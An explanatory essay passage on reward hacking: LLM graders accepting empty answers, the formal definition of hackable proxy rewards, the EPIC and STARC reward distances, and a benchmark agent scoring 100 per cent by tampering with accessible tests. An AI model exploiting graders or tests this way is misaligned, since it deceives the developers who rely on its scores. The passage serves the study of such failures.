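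*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often graders accepted ten answers that contained no solution. On one set of questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful one 70.5 per cent of the time. A model from the same family, about a tenth the size, accepted them 9.0 per cent of the time, so a larger model isn't necessarily a safer grader.

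This matters most when developers use the grader as a training reward. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the problems and the grader judges all its answers correctly. The model earns an average reward of 0.60. It would earn about 0.70 by always giving the most successful empty answer, so training would push it towards doing that instead of solving problems.

When Qwen2.5-72B graded answers without seeing the question, only comparing them with a reference, the average rate at which it accepted empty answers fell from 51.4 to 4.9 per cent. But on a second set of questions, it still accepted several of the empty answers more than half the time. Hiding the question also makes it harder to recognise correct answers, because a grader often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

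A grader that rejects empty answers can still reward bad ones. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) gave models a marking scheme and a correct solution, then asked them to grade flawed proofs for mathematics olympiad problems. Some gave up to 22 times as many points as human experts did. Newer graders may do better, but developers need to test each one on plausible wrong answers as well as empty ones.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

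Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of how a reward that separates good systems from idle ones can still go wrong. They compare a true reward with a proxy, a reward that stands in for it. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. A system that changes from one policy to the other can then gain under the proxy while the true return falls.

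Two kinds of proxy are safe by this definition. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy improves it. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only safe proxies for a non-trivial true reward if we consider all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows both.

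They give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can't choose at random, this pair of rewards is unhackable. To increase its proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can neglect is the kitchen, so the total number of clean rooms never falls when the proxy reward rises.

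The pair becomes hackable if the robot can roll a die:

| Policy | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house on a six, otherwise do nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The second policy is better under the proxy and worse for the owner.

We can find such a policy by mixing the best policy, which cleans everything, with the worst, which cleans nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen is as good as a one-in-three chance of cleaning the whole house under the true reward, but only as good as cleaning nothing under the proxy. So a policy that has a smaller chance of cleaning the whole house, such as one in six, and otherwise cleans nothing is better than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy but worse under the true reward. The same argument works for any two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent, provided that a policy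 can remember the result of a die roll. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues use a different proof, based on how often each policy takes each action in each state.

Under a trivial proxy, an idle system earns as much as any other. If a capable system earns more than an idle one, the proxy passes the do-nothing test and isn't trivial. The theorem then implies that, over all stochastic policies, the proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable.

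### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that considering only policies that score close to the maximum under the proxy does not avoid hackability, and neither does considering only policies that hardly ever choose at random, because each restriction still leaves room to vary every action probability slightly.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite world, usually allows a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they visit each state and take each action. For example, the policies do lie on one line if the cleaning robot can only do nothing, clean the whole house half the time, or always clean it. Any reward for clean rooms then ranks these policies in that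 order, in reverse order, or all equal, so the only safe proxies are equivalent or trivial.

A small world has few such safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues analysed a world with the same layout as our two rooms and γ = 0.5. There are 24 ways to rank its four deterministic policies without ties, and rewards can produce 12 of them. For each of those 12, there is only one pair of policies that a simplified reward can make equal without making all four equal.

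Small changes in the true reward can also make a proxy unsafe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This pair is unhackable over deterministic policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, but the owner prefers the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. Considering only deterministic policies is also unrealistic for many language models, which usually choose their words partly at random.

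Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is very strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find those policies. For example, a dishwashing robot could do more good by solving climate change and leaving the dishes dirty, but it is unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice, especially if the system doesn't search very hard.

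A weaker guarantee may be enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the learned reward. If the pair of rewards is unhackable over this set, the second policy can't beat the reference under the learned reward while doing worse under the true one. We could use an idle system as the reference, but then we would learn only whether the trained system does worse than an idle one. In the two-room world, comparing "always stay" with the other three policies covers three of the six pairs.

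### Measuring the distance between two rewards

We can estimate how much harm a proxy might do, which hackability doesn't show, by measuring its distance from a reference reward. Training a system on the proxy and watching what it does is simpler, but can miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The system still goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the state the user likes least.

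Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which they calculate in two stages. They first remove potentials, the numbers attached to states that change the rewards without changing the best policies. They then calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen range of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

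For example, the potential we used earlier turned the reward for ending a step in room 1 into 10 for arriving there, −10 for leaving and 0 for staying in either room. If we give all transitions equal weight, the first stage turns both versions into +0.5 for entering room 1 and −0.5 for entering room 2, so the distance between them is 0.

Now suppose the owner's true reward is 1 for each delivery, meaning each move from room 2 to room 1. With γ = 0.9, some possible proxies have these distances from it:

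| Proxy | EPIC distance from the delivery reward |
|---|---|
| 5 for each delivery | 0 |
| 1 for each change of room | 0.05 |
| 1 for each step that ends in room 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 for each step without a change of room | Nearly 1 |

A reward for changing rooms is a good proxy for what the owner wants, because every second change is a delivery. Her original reward, for ending each step in room 1, is hardly a better proxy than an unrelated reward.

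Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the true return lost by optimising the proxy. The limit approaches zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the reward for changing rooms, the limit is more than 30, although no policy can earn more than 5.26 from deliveries. The actual loss is zero, because always switching rooms is the best policy under both rewards.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness of EPIC. EPIC's first stage may use transitions unlike any in the training data, and a learned reward is likely to be inaccurate on such transitions.

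*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between two rewards in a given environment. It ignores potentials, scale, and differences that average out over the possible next states. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, some change of policy scores at least as well under the proxy but lowers the true return, and the largest such loss is bounded above and below by fixed multiples of the distance. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because every policy earns the same return in a world where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by using a separate distance for each environment.

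In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds of 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates can be poor in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, while the estimate for the true reward and its opposite was 1.71. These estimates could rank the proxies but couldn't show that any was correct. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when few of the possible transitions have been sampled.

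### When there is no reference reward

All these distances are measured from a reference reward, so if the reference is bad, a small distance only shows that the candidate is bad in a similar way. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest learning several rewards by different methods or from different data and looking for clusters, since a large cluster is more likely to be correct. This helps if the methods make independent errors. But if they all learn from people who prefer histories that end closer to a goal, the learned rewards may all wrongly assign value to progress towards the goal in itself.

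The do-nothing test works without a reference reward, because it needs only a judgement that some tasks require action and that a system which does nothing shouldn't get credit for them. A reward that fails the test on those tasks is faulty, whatever the true reward is. But a reward can pass and still give its highest score to the wrong behaviour. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, left its tests accessible to agents, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any jobs. An idle agent wouldn't have exposed this fault, because exploiting it requires interfering with the tests.

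The owner of the two rooms could be misled in the same way if she started her robot in room 2. An idle robot would earn 0 and the best policy would earn 10, the widest possible gap, but the best policy is to deliver one parcel and then stop. She would discover this only by looking at what that policy does.
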